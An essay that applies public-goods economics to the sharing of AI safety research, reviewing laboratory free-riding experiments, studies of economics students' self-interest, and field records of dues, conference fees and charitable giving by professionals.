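# Do expert researchers contribute to shared goods? Free-riding, incentives and the sharing of AI safety results

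## Public goods, free-riding and what researchers have to share

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot easily stop anyone from using. A stable climate is a common example. Public goods encourage free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while contributing less than one's share, or nothing. When enough people free-ride, the group ends up with less of the good than its members would have been willing to pay for.

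Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) produces public goods. A safety finding is a result about how an AI system fails or causes harm, or about how to prevent it, and it can help every developer who reads it. An evaluation tool is software, a task set or a benchmark for measuring what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves, and it can help everyone who runs it. Whoever does the work has to supply the time and money to make and release either one. Simple theory therefore predicts that people will do too little safety work and share too little of it. Most of the evidence on whether highly trained people behave this way comes from students and from scientists in other fields, and it may not carry over to AI researchers or to the companies that employ them.

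### Which parts of safety research fit the definition

A good can meet one half of the definition without the other. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the two halves to sort goods into four types. Fish in the open ocean are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, because it serves many users at once but its operator can shut people out. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and any oil used is gone. A stable climate is a public good, because no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

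A safety finding in an open publication is also a public good, because reading it does not use it up and its author cannot take it back. Open access matters here, since Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods. A private test set is also a club good at best, because whoever holds it decides who may run it. Wide circulation can even use it up, since the scores mean little if the questions and answers get into the training data of the models being tested. An unpublished method does not wear out with use, but secrecy keeps others from it unless someone leaks or rediscovers it. Dalrymple (2003), in *Scientific Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, makes the same reservation about science in general: knowledge in its pure form is a classic public good, but other forces can limit how public it is in practice. Computing power, research money and specialised staff are ordinary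 private goods, because one team's use of them prevents another's.

Knowledge becomes a public good when it is released, so contributing means both doing the research and releasing it. A developer can free-ride at either step. It may do no safety research and read everyone else's, or it may do excellent safety research, keep all of it private, and still read its rivals' papers. Private research may make the developer's own systems safer, which has some value to the public, but it adds nothing to the shared knowledge the developer draws on.

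### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues also argue that AI safety itself is a public good, as well as the research that supports it. Harm from a badly controlled AI system can cross borders, and protection against that harm reaches people who paid nothing for it. A company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit, so markets will tend to supply too little safety. Governments may also be tempted to hold back on safety if they fear that a rival will spend the same money on offensive capabilities.

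The paper gives a conceptual reason to expect underinvestment in safety work, but it does not measure how much goes undone. Its sixteen authors do not all endorse every point.

Blomquist and colleagues also acknowledge that the "public good" label fits some safety work badly. The most serious problem is probably that safety work and capability work overlap. Better interpretability (methods for working out what goes on inside a model) can improve oversight, but it can also help someone build a more powerful system. They think that monitoring for harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms separate cleanly from capabilities, but that technical alignment research and reliability improvements do not. Sharing results of the second kind also gives away a commercial or military advantage. It may not benefit everyone else either, because a careless recipient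 gets the capability too. The textbook model of a public good assumes that more of it is better for everyone, and that assumption can fail here.

Treating safety as everyone's responsibility may also place too little of it on the few developers who create most of the hazard. Calling safety a public good could reduce private investment if companies expect to have to give away the safety advances they pay for. And some actors may not need a collective solution. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake, and enough resources, to provide a public good whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to great powers, and it might also apply to a very large AI company.

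### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding in the laboratory with the public goods game, in which each player divides money between a private account and a group account that pays every member. In the standard version, each of N players starts with the same endowment and earns

payoff = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions, with 1/N < m < 1.

The number m is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each group member receives for every token one player puts into the group account. Individual and group interests conflict because m is below 1 but above 1/N. A player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, while the group as a whole gets back more.

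In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, a player who puts a token in the group account gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, and the other three players get 1.2 between them.

| Who contributes | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 | 28 | 92 |
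| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |

A player earns 12 tokens more by giving nothing than by giving everything, whatever the other three do. Game theorists call giving nothing a dominant strategy. Yet if all four players follow it, they finish with 20 tokens each, when they could have had 32 each by all giving everything. Three contributors with one free-rider still do better (24 each) than if nobody gave, but two contributors with two free-riders do worse (16 each).

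### What people do in the game

Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, surveyed the first two decades of public goods experiments. In his simplest example, four undergraduates each get $5 and decide once how much to put in a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. Theory based on pure self-interest predicts no contributions. Total contributions are generally $8 to $12, or 40 to 60% of the maximum, with some players giving everything and some giving nothing.

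That generosity tends not to last. The sociologists Marwell and Ames had reported high giving in one-shot games, and economists who doubted this result ran games with repeated rounds. In one experiment, by Isaac, McCue and Plott, groups of ten earned 50% of the maximum possible gain from the public good in the first round and 9% by the fifth.

How fast giving falls depends on the incentives. Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran ten rounds with m at either 0.3 or 0.75. Contributions fell from 43% of the endowment to 17% at 0.3, but only from 60% to 57% at 0.75. In later experiments with 40 and 100 players, moving m between 0.3 and 0.75 made no clear difference, and large groups at the lower value gave more than small ones had. Ledyard notes that most economists expected the opposite. Communication also raises contributions. In a game by Dawes and colleagues, 31% of players contributed when they could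 not communicate and 71% when they could discuss the decision.

Ledyard doubted, with good reason, that all this giving was kindness. Saijo and Yamaguchi set m above 1 in some of their games, so that contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. Subjects given a rough payoff table still held back about half. Anyone who counts giving 40% at a loss as altruism should also count this withholding as spite, and confusion seems a likelier explanation of both. When the experimenters handed out a detailed payoff table, average giving in the ordinary game dropped from 34% to about 20%.

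Confusion does not explain all contributions, however. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated what a contribution costs the giver from what it brings to others, which the standard game changes together. Their 32 undergraduates divided 25 tokens, each worth 5 cents if kept. In groups of four, with every other member receiving 6 cents per token given, subjects gave 10.5 tokens on average when a contributed token returned 2 cents to the giver, and 14.3 when it returned 4. In pairs, with the giver's own return fixed at 4 cents, average giving rose from 6.7 tokens to 14.5 as the partner's return rose from 2 cents to 12. Subjects who were only confused about their own earnings would have had no reason to respond to their partner's. For safety research, this suggests two separate ways to encourage sharing, making release less burdensome and making its value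 to others clearer, although students dividing small sums are in a very different position from researchers in a laboratory.

Much of the remaining pattern comes from conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when they expect or see others contribute more. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked subjects how much they would give if the others gave various amounts. Half were conditional cooperators and about a third were free-riders.

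Contributions in a group with that mixture tend to fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people want to match what others give, but at a slightly lower level. In a hypothetical group where everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and then nine-tenths of the previous round's average, giving drops below 4 tokens by the tenth round, even though nobody has become more selfish. It is far from certain that researchers behave like this, but if they do, their beliefs about other laboratories' openness could matter as much as their own goodwill.

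### Four ways that contributions combine

The game adds contributions together, but many shared goods combine them differently. The payoff structure is the rule for combining individual contributions into the shared result.

When a shared good depends on the sum of contributions, every contribution counts equally. A public catalogue of model failures comes close, since each new report makes it more useful. Under a weakest-link structure, the smallest contribution determines the result. Blomquist and colleagues apply this to the spread of dangerous development. If an unsafe system built anywhere threatens everyone, then everyone's protection depends on the least careful place. Under a best-shot structure, the largest contribution determines the result and the rest add nothing. Their example is a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification),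 which one team could make and everyone could adopt.

In a threshold structure, the group gets nothing until contributions reach a minimum total. A common format for reporting AI incidents is a plausible example, because it is of little use until enough developers adopt it. A player's contribution can be wasted, but it can also be the one that brings the total up to the minimum. Ledyard reports that Suleiman and Rapoport put players in groups of five, gave each player 5 units and varied the threshold. When the threshold was 10 units, players gave 53% of their endowment and groups secured the good 85% of the time. When it was 20 units, players gave 73% but groups succeeded only 39% of the time.

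People might hold back in such games because they fear wasting their money or because they hope to enjoy the good for free. Dawes and colleagues tested the two motives separately. Each of seven players could give or keep $5, and everyone received $10 if at least three gave. In the plain version, 51% gave. In a second version, which refunded contributors if the group fell short, 61% gave. In a third, which offered no refund but removed the free-rider's extra profit, 86% gave. In this experiment, the hope of free-riding held people back more than the fear of losing their money.

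### Credit for being first

Science has long countered free-riding by rewarding researchers who share. Under the priority rule, credit for a result goes to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out how odd it is that scientists establish a private claim to a result by giving it away. Publishing lets anyone use the result, but it is also the only way for the discoverer to earn credit for it. Stephan and Levin (1996) judge that the interest in priority goes a long way towards solving the public-good problem, because it gets scientists to share quickly.

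Suppose each token contributed in the game also earns the contributor credit worth r tokens. A player then gains by contributing whenever m + r exceeds 1. If m = 0.4, any credit worth more than 0.6 tokens removes the conflict between self-interest and the group's interest, and a perfectly selfish player contributes everything.

But only some work earns credit, and only for whoever publishes it first. A researcher who fears being scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same result first, has a reason to keep data and unfinished methods private until the paper is out. Maintaining a test suite or writing up a failed approach may bring little credit, however useful it is to others. In such cases r is small, and researchers face the original dilemma again.

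The priority rule also belongs to one kind of institution. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), drawing on Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), contrast science with technology. Scientists treat knowledge as a public good, and priority rewards them for disclosing it. People working in technology seek income from their discoveries through the market, which often means controlling who can use them. A company that hires scientists to build products belongs partly to each.

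### Researcher, team and company

The "AI researchers" who share or withhold safety work are three different decision-makers, and the same release can benefit one of them and leave another worse off.

Sharing results takes an individual researcher hours but earns credit, which helps with getting the next job. A research team splits the credit among its members. It may have to spend weeks making its code usable by others, and it loses any head start the code gave it on the next paper. Publishing improves a company's reputation somewhat and may make hiring easier, but it also helps rivals and embarrasses the company if the finding concerns a flaw in its own product.

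The company has one reason to share safety results that matters little to a researcher's career. Much of AI risk is a shared hazard, meaning that one developer's conduct creates a risk for all developers and for others. A frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, could lose customers or face harsher rules after a rival's accident. Helping the rival avoid that accident may be worth losing some competitive advantage.

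These payoffs can conflict. A researcher may want to publish a method that the company wants to keep private because it also improves the product. Or a company may want to release an evaluation tool to help its reputation, while the engineer who would have to document it doesn't expect to get a paper out of the work. The undergraduates in Ledyard's experiments had a few dollars at stake and decided alone, with no employer to consult, so their choices are evidence about individuals. The generosity of a company's researchers is one of several influences on its decision to publish, and it may be a small one.

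## Laboratory games with economists and other trained groups

Most experiments on whether trained people free-ride more than others compare economics students with other students. Economics is an obvious field to test because its students learn the theory that predicts free-riding and might come to act on it.

### The Wisconsin graduate students

In the best-known comparison, *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981), Marwell and Ames ran a series of public goods games by telephone and post. For the basic version, they recruited 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, gave each one 225 tokens, and told them they belonged to a group of 80. Each student decided once how to divide the tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned the student 1 cent. A token in the group account earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among all 80 members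 whether or not they had contributed.

Free-riding was much more tempting here than in the four-player game described earlier. The marginal per-capita return was only about 0.03, so a student who contributed all 225 tokens gave up $2.25 and could expect about 6 cents back. If everybody gave everything, each would earn $4.95, compared with $2.25 if nobody gave. A single free-rider in an otherwise generous group would earn $6.65. The students still gave 42% of their tokens on average.

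Marwell and Ames then varied the rules and the players. Their abstract mentions eleven experiments, but the paper describes twelve, and the players in the twelfth were economics graduate students.

| Experiment | Share of tokens given to the group |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic game | 42% |
| 2. Unequal tokens, or unequal shares of the group's earnings | 53% |
| 3. Threshold, with almost no return below 8,000 tokens | 51% |
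| 4. Groups of four with a threshold (players who could not profit by providing the good alone) | 60% |
| 5. Players with experience of the game, double stakes | 47% |
| 6. Stakes five times as high | 28–35% |
| 7–9. Second chance to invest after news of others' choices | 46–50% |
| 10. Manipulated news that the group had given 7%, 48% or 88% | 43%, 50%, 44% |
| 11. New university students, with group earnings paid to each player or spent together | 43%, 84% |
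| 12. First-semester economics graduate students, double stakes | 20% |

Most groups gave between 40 and 60%, and somewhat less when the stakes were higher. Giving nearly doubled when students who expected to live on the same dormitory floor had to spend the group's earnings together, for instance on a party or a hi-fi. Players gave about the same whether they heard that the others had given 7% or 88%, which is odd given later work on conditional cooperation.

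The 32 economics graduate students, all in their first semester at the University of Wisconsin, gave 20% of their tokens, less than the players in any of the other eleven experiments. Later accounts often compare this with 49%, the average that *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) gives for those eleven. Marwell and Ames do not report that average. They compared the economists with the players of the basic game, who gave 42%, and found the difference significant at the 5% level. This is the better comparison, because the rules were the same except that the graduate students' tokens were worth twice as much. The doubling probably explains little of the gap, since the players in experiment 5 also had doubled tokens and gave 47%.

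Marwell and Ames also asked players what a fair contribution would be, and whether they had been concerned about fairness when they decided. More than three-quarters of the non-economists thought it fair to give about half or more, and over a quarter thought it fair to give everything. Those who gave most both cared about fairness and thought a fair contribution was a large one. More than a third of the economists refused to say what was fair or gave answers too complicated to classify. The economists who answered were much more likely to call little or no contribution fair. Economists overall were about half as likely as other players to say they had been concerned about fairness.

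Marwell and Ames also consulted a small panel of prominent academics, nearly all of them economists. The six who predicted how people would play expected contributions of about 20% on average. This matched what the economics graduate students gave, though most groups gave more than twice as much.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. Marwell and Ames tested no graduate students from other fields, so the economists differed from the high school students in age and education as well as in subject. Frank and colleagues doubt that age explains the gap, because older students in their own experiment cooperated more. Sex is harder to rule out, because the basic game had equal numbers of boys and girls, while economics graduate classes of the time were mostly male, and men tended to cooperate less in Frank and colleagues' experiment. Marwell and Ames do not report what share of their economists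 were men.

*The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) also mentions a failed attempt at replication by Isaac, McCue and Plott. They used the repeated game described earlier, in which cooperation collapsed within five rounds. Marwell and Ames concede that their players chose only once or twice and had little chance to learn from experience. Other people might have started playing like economists after a few rounds.

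### Economics majors in the prisoner's dilemma

Frank, Gilovich and Regan made a cleaner comparison, between undergraduates majoring in economics and other undergraduates. They used the prisoner's dilemma, which reduces the conflict in the public goods game to two players and an all-or-nothing choice between cooperating and defecting.

The students met in groups of three and spent some time getting to know one another. Each then went to a separate room and chose whether to cooperate in a game with each of the other two. The researchers paid each student a single sum that combined the results of both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. In one version, students could promise to cooperate, knowing that nobody could hold them to it. In the other versions, they could talk for up to ten or up to thirty minutes but could not make promises about their choices.

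| | Economics majors who defected | Other students who defected |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Promises not allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |

Part of the overall gap arises because a larger share of economics students were men, who were about 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, other things equal. After controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues still found economics majors about 17 points more likely to defect than other students. That estimate excludes the 60 of 267 students who cooperated with one partner and defected on the other.

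Economics majors defected more than other students in the other versions of the game, but the gap almost vanished when students could make promises. Frank and colleagues recorded several of the students' conversations, and in every one each student promised both partners to cooperate. Students could have broken their promises without penalty or detection, yet most economics majors cooperated.

Frank and colleagues regard the games without promises as closer to everyday life, because people rarely get to promise one another face to face that they won't litter on a deserted beach. This reasoning applies less obviously to a small research field than to littering, because researchers meet at conferences, write papers together and can make commitments to named colleagues.

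Carter and Irons (1991), whose work Frank and colleagues describe, found a similar difference in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Economics majors proposed to keep $6.15 on average, against $5.44 for other students. As receivers, they would accept as little as $1.70, against $2.44. But the proposers had won their role by scoring higher in a word game, so the economics majors may have thought that a better score deserved a larger share.

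### Do economists expect less of others?

An economics student might defect because she cares more about money than other students do, or because she expects her partner to defect. Evidence that others cooperate might persuade her to cooperate in the second case, but would not in the first.

Frank and colleagues found evidence of both pessimism and self-interest among economics students. In their experiment, economics students were 42% more likely than others to predict that a partner would defect. To separate the two motives, the researchers also asked a different set of students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58% said they would still defect, compared with 34% of 41 students from other fields. Pessimism cannot explain that gap, because the students were told to assume that their partner would cooperate. However,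 no money was at stake, and the economics students may have treated it as a test question with a right answer.

Gerlach studied this more closely in a three-role game with 165 students at a British university (42 in economics, 60 in arts subjects and 63 in sciences). A proposer receives £12 and offers some of it to a receiver. A judge, who has £7, can accept the offer or pay £2 to cancel it and divide the £12 differently. Purely selfish judges would never pay, and proposers who counted on that would offer nothing. Every student played all three roles, and Gerlach first asked each one what offer they expected to receive.

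| | Economics | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer made | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Average offer expected | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Judges who paid to overturn an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

All three groups had much the same idea of a fair offer. Economics students were somewhat less likely to mention fairness when they explained their choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. This differs from what Marwell and Ames found among their graduate students. Economics students both made and expected lower offers, and Gerlach estimates that their expectations account for about 53% of the gap in offers.

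The estimate assumes that expectations shaped offers, not the other way round. Gerlach asked about expectations first for this reason, but he accepts that some students may have decided what to offer as soon as they read the rules. Offers in this game are also partly strategic, since a generous proposer may only be trying to avoid a veto. Payment was also uncertain, because Gerlach paid only 21 randomly chosen participants.

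The judges' choices are harder to explain by expectations alone. Gerlach argues that people who do not expect others to follow a norm feel less obliged to enforce it. But a judge has already seen the offer, and a student who wanted to keep the £2 would also let an unfair offer pass. Gerlach's results make it likely that pessimism partly explains why economics students give less, but they do not show that economics students are otherwise as generous as everyone else.

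### Nurses and police cadets

Very few of these comparisons involve working professionals. Gerlach's account of earlier research includes an exception, an experiment by Cadsby and Maynes (1998) that compared nurses with economics and business students in a threshold public goods game. The students contributed less than the nurses.

In a threshold game, unlike the standard game, giving nothing is not always the best selfish choice, which affects how to read this result. Suppose five players need to raise 10 units between them, and the good is worth 4 units to each. If the other four give 8, a selfish fifth player should give the missing 2, because she gains 4. If the other four give nothing, she should give nothing either. Both outcomes are stable, and which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. The students may therefore have given less because they trusted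 the group less, without being any greedier than the nurses.

The nurses and the students probably also differed in age and in the share of women, both of which can affect giving. The nurses had also chosen a caring profession, so they may have been more cooperative before they entered it. Even if the two groups gave very different amounts, we could not tell whether professional experience had made the nurses more cooperative.

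Ahmed (2008) compared 90 economics students, humanities students and police cadets. *University students, economics education, and self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023), a systematic review, includes this experiment. Economics students cooperated less in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, even a selfish player does best by cooperating if they expect their partner to cooperate, so this result also points towards pessimism about partners. The cadets were still in training, so we can learn little from them about experienced police officers.

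### The balance of studies

Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues searched three databases and identified 29 studies that compare economics or business students with other students on some measure of self-interest. Their table of findings has 28 entries. In 21 of these, economics or business students were more self-interested, at least on some measure or in some subgroup. In five, the difference was not statistically significant. In one of the remaining two, economics students were no less cooperative than others (James and colleagues, 2001), and in the other they were more cooperative (Hu and Liu, 2003).

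That is 75% of the entries. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues give a higher figure, 86% of papers, but their own table does not support it. A simple count also overstates the evidence, because some of the 21 found only partial differences. Cappelen and colleagues (2015) found a significant difference only among women, and Cox (1998) found one on only two of four questions.

A count of this kind treats every study alike, although one had 16 participants and others used the records of tens of thousands of students. It also combines measures as different as choices in games with real money, answers to questions about values, and donations. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues rate 72% of the studies as at high risk of selection bias, meaning that the groups may have differed in more than what they studied. Most of the papers do not report participants' age and sex, although both matter in these games.

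The search may have missed relevant work because it required words such as "self-interest" or "selfish", which a paper about free-riding or cooperation might not contain. Neither Marwell and Ames nor Cadsby and Maynes is among the 29.

Even so, economics and business students do seem to give somewhat less on average than other students. Studies have found this difference in many countries and many games, with too few exceptions to cancel it out. Its size is much less certain, because it varies with the game and can shrink to almost nothing, as it did with the promises.

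### Selection or training?

A profession may attract people who already behave in a certain way (a selection effect), or its education may change how they behave (a training effect). If economics students were already less generous before their first lecture, their behaviour is not evidence of how expertise changes people.

Marwell and Ames could not decide whether studying economics makes people free-ride or whether the subject attracts people who already do. Their graduate students had only just started, and only two of the 32 could name the theory behind the experiment when asked afterwards, so graduate training could hardly have made them free-ride. But they may have learned to do so as undergraduates.

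Frank and colleagues compared students in the first two years of university with those in the last two. In the games without promises, economics majors defected at about the same rate in both groups, while other students defected about a third more often in the earlier years than in the later ones. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that training in economics holds back the growth in cooperation that students would otherwise show. But Gerlach warns that differences between year groups can arise without anyone changing, for example if the less selfish students drop out of economics.

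Frank and colleagues also surveyed the same students at the start and end of a semester. They asked how likely people were to return a lost envelope with $100 in it, or to tell a supplier about a computer missing from the bill. Answers grew more cynical in a microeconomics course whose lecturer specialised partly in game theory and heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, but not in another microeconomics course or in an astronomy course that served as a control. This suggests that what is taught might matter more than the subject. But the questions were hypothetical, and the astronomy group had only 30 students.

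Two recent studies followed students over time and reached opposite conclusions. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, using a nutrition class as the control group. Students played games for real money at the start and end of the semester, and also guessed how others would play. The researchers compared the change among economics students with the change among nutrition students. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that existed at the start and anything that affects both groups equally.

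They found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest, whatever the content of the course. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, a short account of the same study, Girardi (2024) reports that the economics students were slightly less generous at the start of the semester, which he interprets as selection. Of the 295 students enrolled in the five courses, 207 took part, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Students in an intermediate course have also usually taken an introductory one, so a change caused by their first exposure to economics would look like selection here.

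Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, used the same method on three successive cohorts of a bachelor's programme in business and economics, with more than 900 students. These students became less prosocial over time relative to a comparable control group. Younger students changed more, and the effect differed between majors such as accounting, finance and economics.

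The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in length and in what they measured. Girardi and colleagues measured the effect of one course over a few months, while Sundemo and Löfgren followed students through a degree programme. These students take many courses, most of them perhaps in business, and spend years among classmates who plan similar careers. Sundemo and Löfgren also measured values, whereas Girardi and colleagues measured choices with money at stake. Sundemo and Löfgren (2022) report in *Isolating Nature from Nurture*, an earlier version of their paper, that students with more prosocial attitudes gave more to charity in a paid game. This makes their measure of values more credible, but it does not show that a student whose stated values become less prosocial will also give less.

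Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) conclude in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* that selection and training contribute roughly equally to the difference in giving between business and social work students. In 2010, 218 students of business administration and social work in Berlin divided money between themselves and strangers in six games. The first-term students played in the first week of their studies, so their courses could not yet have influenced them. First-term business students already gave less than first-term social work students, 39% of the available money compared with 46%. They were also about twice as likely to give nothing, and business students in their final term were about three times as likely.

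| | Girardi and colleagues | Sundemo and Löfgren | Petersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject studied | Intermediate microeconomics | Business and economics degree | Business administration degree |
| Control group | Nutrition class | Comparable students | Social work students |
| Main measure | Paid games and beliefs about others | Prosocial values | Paid games |
| Time span | One semester, same students | Several stages of a degree, same students | First term against final term, different students |
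| Finding on training | No discernible effect | Students became less prosocial | Final-term students gave less |

Gerlach's objection applies to the Berlin estimate of the training effect because the first-term and final-term students were different people. The final-term business students were also almost four years older on average. The estimate of selection depends on using social workers as the comparison group. Petersen and colleagues note that people in games of this kind usually give a little under 30%. By that standard, the new business students were generous and the new social workers were exceptionally so.

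Petersen and colleagues found that first-term and final-term business students differed significantly in behaviour but not in broad values. Sundemo and Löfgren found that values did change. Researchers do not yet agree on what training changes, if it changes anything.

Petersen and colleagues describe a study with a stronger design, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) compared applicants just above and just below cut-offs in the Chinese college admission system. These applicants are nearly alike, so later differences between them probably come from what they studied. Chen and colleagues found no difference between economics students and others in three games. By contrast, the review by Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues includes an experiment by Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) in which even brief exposure to the assumptions of standard economics made participants act more selfishly, though this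 effect could fade within a week.

The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for training. In several of these studies, new economics and business students were less generous than others, while the evidence for a training effect varies with the method used. A small training effect over a whole degree is plausible, but these experiments fall well short of showing that studying economics makes people selfish.

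### From economics students to experts

In the studies that Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues reviewed, about two-thirds of the samples included economics students and half included business students. Apart from Ahmed's police cadets, the comparison groups were also all university students. Almost none of this evidence covers people with ten or twenty years in a profession, and none covers people who do research for a living.

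Knowing the theory of a game is also different from professional expertise. An economics student may have learned that defecting is the dominant strategy without ever working as an economist, while a virologist or machine learning engineer with decades of experience may never have seen a payoff matrix. If economics students defect because they are repeating an answer they learned in a lecture, their behaviour is no guide to how an engineer who never studied game theory would act.

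The students most like AI researchers are part of the comparison group in these experiments. Gerlach's science students made the highest offers of his three groups. Hole (2013), also in the review, found business students more selfish than engineering students. Jamil and colleagues (2019) compared business students with a mixed group that included engineers and computer scientists and found no significant difference in egoism. If field of study predicts contributions, people with technical training should contribute about as much as other non-economists and might contribute more than economists.

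That is still a prediction about small sums of money, with no scientific credit or job at stake. The students in these games also had no professional norm of openness to follow.

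## Field records of dues, fees, donations and refereeing

Professionals also decide whether to contribute to shared goods outside the laboratory, usually with no experimenter watching. They pay association dues, register for conferences, give to charity and review one another's papers. Records of these decisions show real conduct, which laboratory games only imitate. But the people recorded differ in income, age and much else, and researchers can seldom control for these differences.

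### Honesty about dues

The American Economic Association charges higher dues to members with higher incomes, but relies on them to report their own incomes. Members who understate their income pay less for the same membership and leave honest members to cover more of the cost. Beil and Laband write in *The American Economic Association Dues Structure* (1996) that prices based on income are extremely rare because customers have an incentive to lie. Yet the association's system had lasted for twenty years, and Beil and Laband's survey of members found some cheating but substantial compliance.

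Laband and Beil (1999), in *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?*, compared economists with members of the American Political Science Association and the American Sociological Association, which also based dues on income. They surveyed members about their incomes and compared the answers with the incomes members had declared when paying their dues. The economist Eric Rasmusen used figures from their tables in a blog post, *Are Economists Selfish?* (2004).

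| | Economists | Political scientists | Sociologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members earning over $50,000 who underpaid | 33% | 26% | 50% |
| Share of dues lost to underpayment | 7% | 9% | 22% |

High-earning economists underpaid more often than high-earning political scientists, but the economists' association lost a slightly smaller share of its dues. Sociologists did worst on both measures, partly because many with middle incomes also claimed to be in the lowest bracket.

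Laband and Beil conclude that economists are significantly more honest than political scientists and, especially, sociologists. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, instead report that Laband and Beil believe the professions do not differ significantly once one allows for how much money members of each association could save by lying. That difference in potential savings is the main confounder, and Laband and Beil's study also did not control for members' personal characteristics. The comparison probably supports only the claim that economists cheat on their dues no more than other social scientists do.

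The method also relies on honest answers to the survey. A sociologist who understated her income to save money might repeat the lie to a researcher, so the figures would not include her cheating. But if members with high incomes were more likely to answer, cheating would look more common than it was.

### Do ethicists pay their conference fees?

If learning the theory of free-riding makes economists free-ride more, years of thinking about moral obligation might make ethicists free-ride less. *Are Ethicists Any More Likely to Pay Their Registration Fees* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) tested this at the Pacific Division meetings of the American Philosophical Association. From 2006 to 2008 the meetings ran largely on an honour system, and even speakers could attend without paying. Members who registered in advance owed $50 to $60, less than the full cost of hosting them.

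Schwitzgebel compared the names on the programmes with the lists of people who had paid, after assistants encrypted both so that he could not identify anyone. Of 750 participants who presented ethics-related material, 74% had paid, compared with 76% of the 885 others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points lower among ethicists to 3 points higher, so any moral advantage ethicists had must have been small.

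Ethicists were more likely than non-ethicists to appear only on the group programme, which ran alongside the main one and whose participants were less likely to pay. *Ethicists No More Likely Than Non-Ethicists to Pay Their Registration Fees* (2012), Schwitzgebel's earlier account of the data, reports that 77% of both ethicists and non-ethicists on the main programme paid, compared with 65% of ethicists and 64% of non-ethicists on the group programme. Some people who did not pay may not have attended, and so owed nothing. Schwitzgebel guesses from experience that about 95% of the people on the programme attended, and absences would bias the comparison only if one group was absent more often than the other.

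Students at highly ranked departments paid more often than the faculty there, 81% against 73%. But students owed only $10 to $15, and the difference was no longer significant after Schwitzgebel controlled for people's roles at the meeting, so it is weak evidence that people become less honest with seniority.

Schwitzgebel's other studies mostly found similar results. In an overview, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher*, he reports that ethicists were no more likely than other professors to answer emails that looked like queries from students. An offer to give $10 to charity made other philosophers more likely to complete a survey, but had no apparent effect on ethicists. In one exception, audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less litter behind. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behave on average like other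 professors, though they note that one or both of them had led every quantitative study published on the question up to then.

### What professors give to charity

Giving to charity resembles the public goods game more closely than paying a fee does, because donations are voluntary. For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan mailed questionnaires to 1,245 professors chosen at random from the directories of 23 disciplines, asking how much each gave to various charities every year. They received 576 usable replies, 75 of them from economists.

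Economists were more than twice as likely to report giving nothing to charity as respondents in any of the six other groups of disciplines. One of those groups combined mathematics, computer science and engineering, the fields closest to AI research, but only 48 of its members replied. Sex does not seem to explain the difference, because the natural sciences are also mostly male and their share of non-givers was only a third of that in economics.

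Most economists did give, though. They gave less than most to public television and to the United Way, a large American charity that often collects in workplaces, but their median gift to other charities was slightly above the median for all disciplines. They also earned more than most professors. Frank and colleagues had no income data, so they estimated each person's income from years of experience, using salaries at one large private university. On these estimates, a non-economist earning $44,000 a year would give almost $900, and one earning $62,000, roughly the median for economists, would give more than $1,400. The economists gave 91% of the amount expected for their estimated incomes. They reported volunteering slightly more hours than average, and voted only slightly less often.

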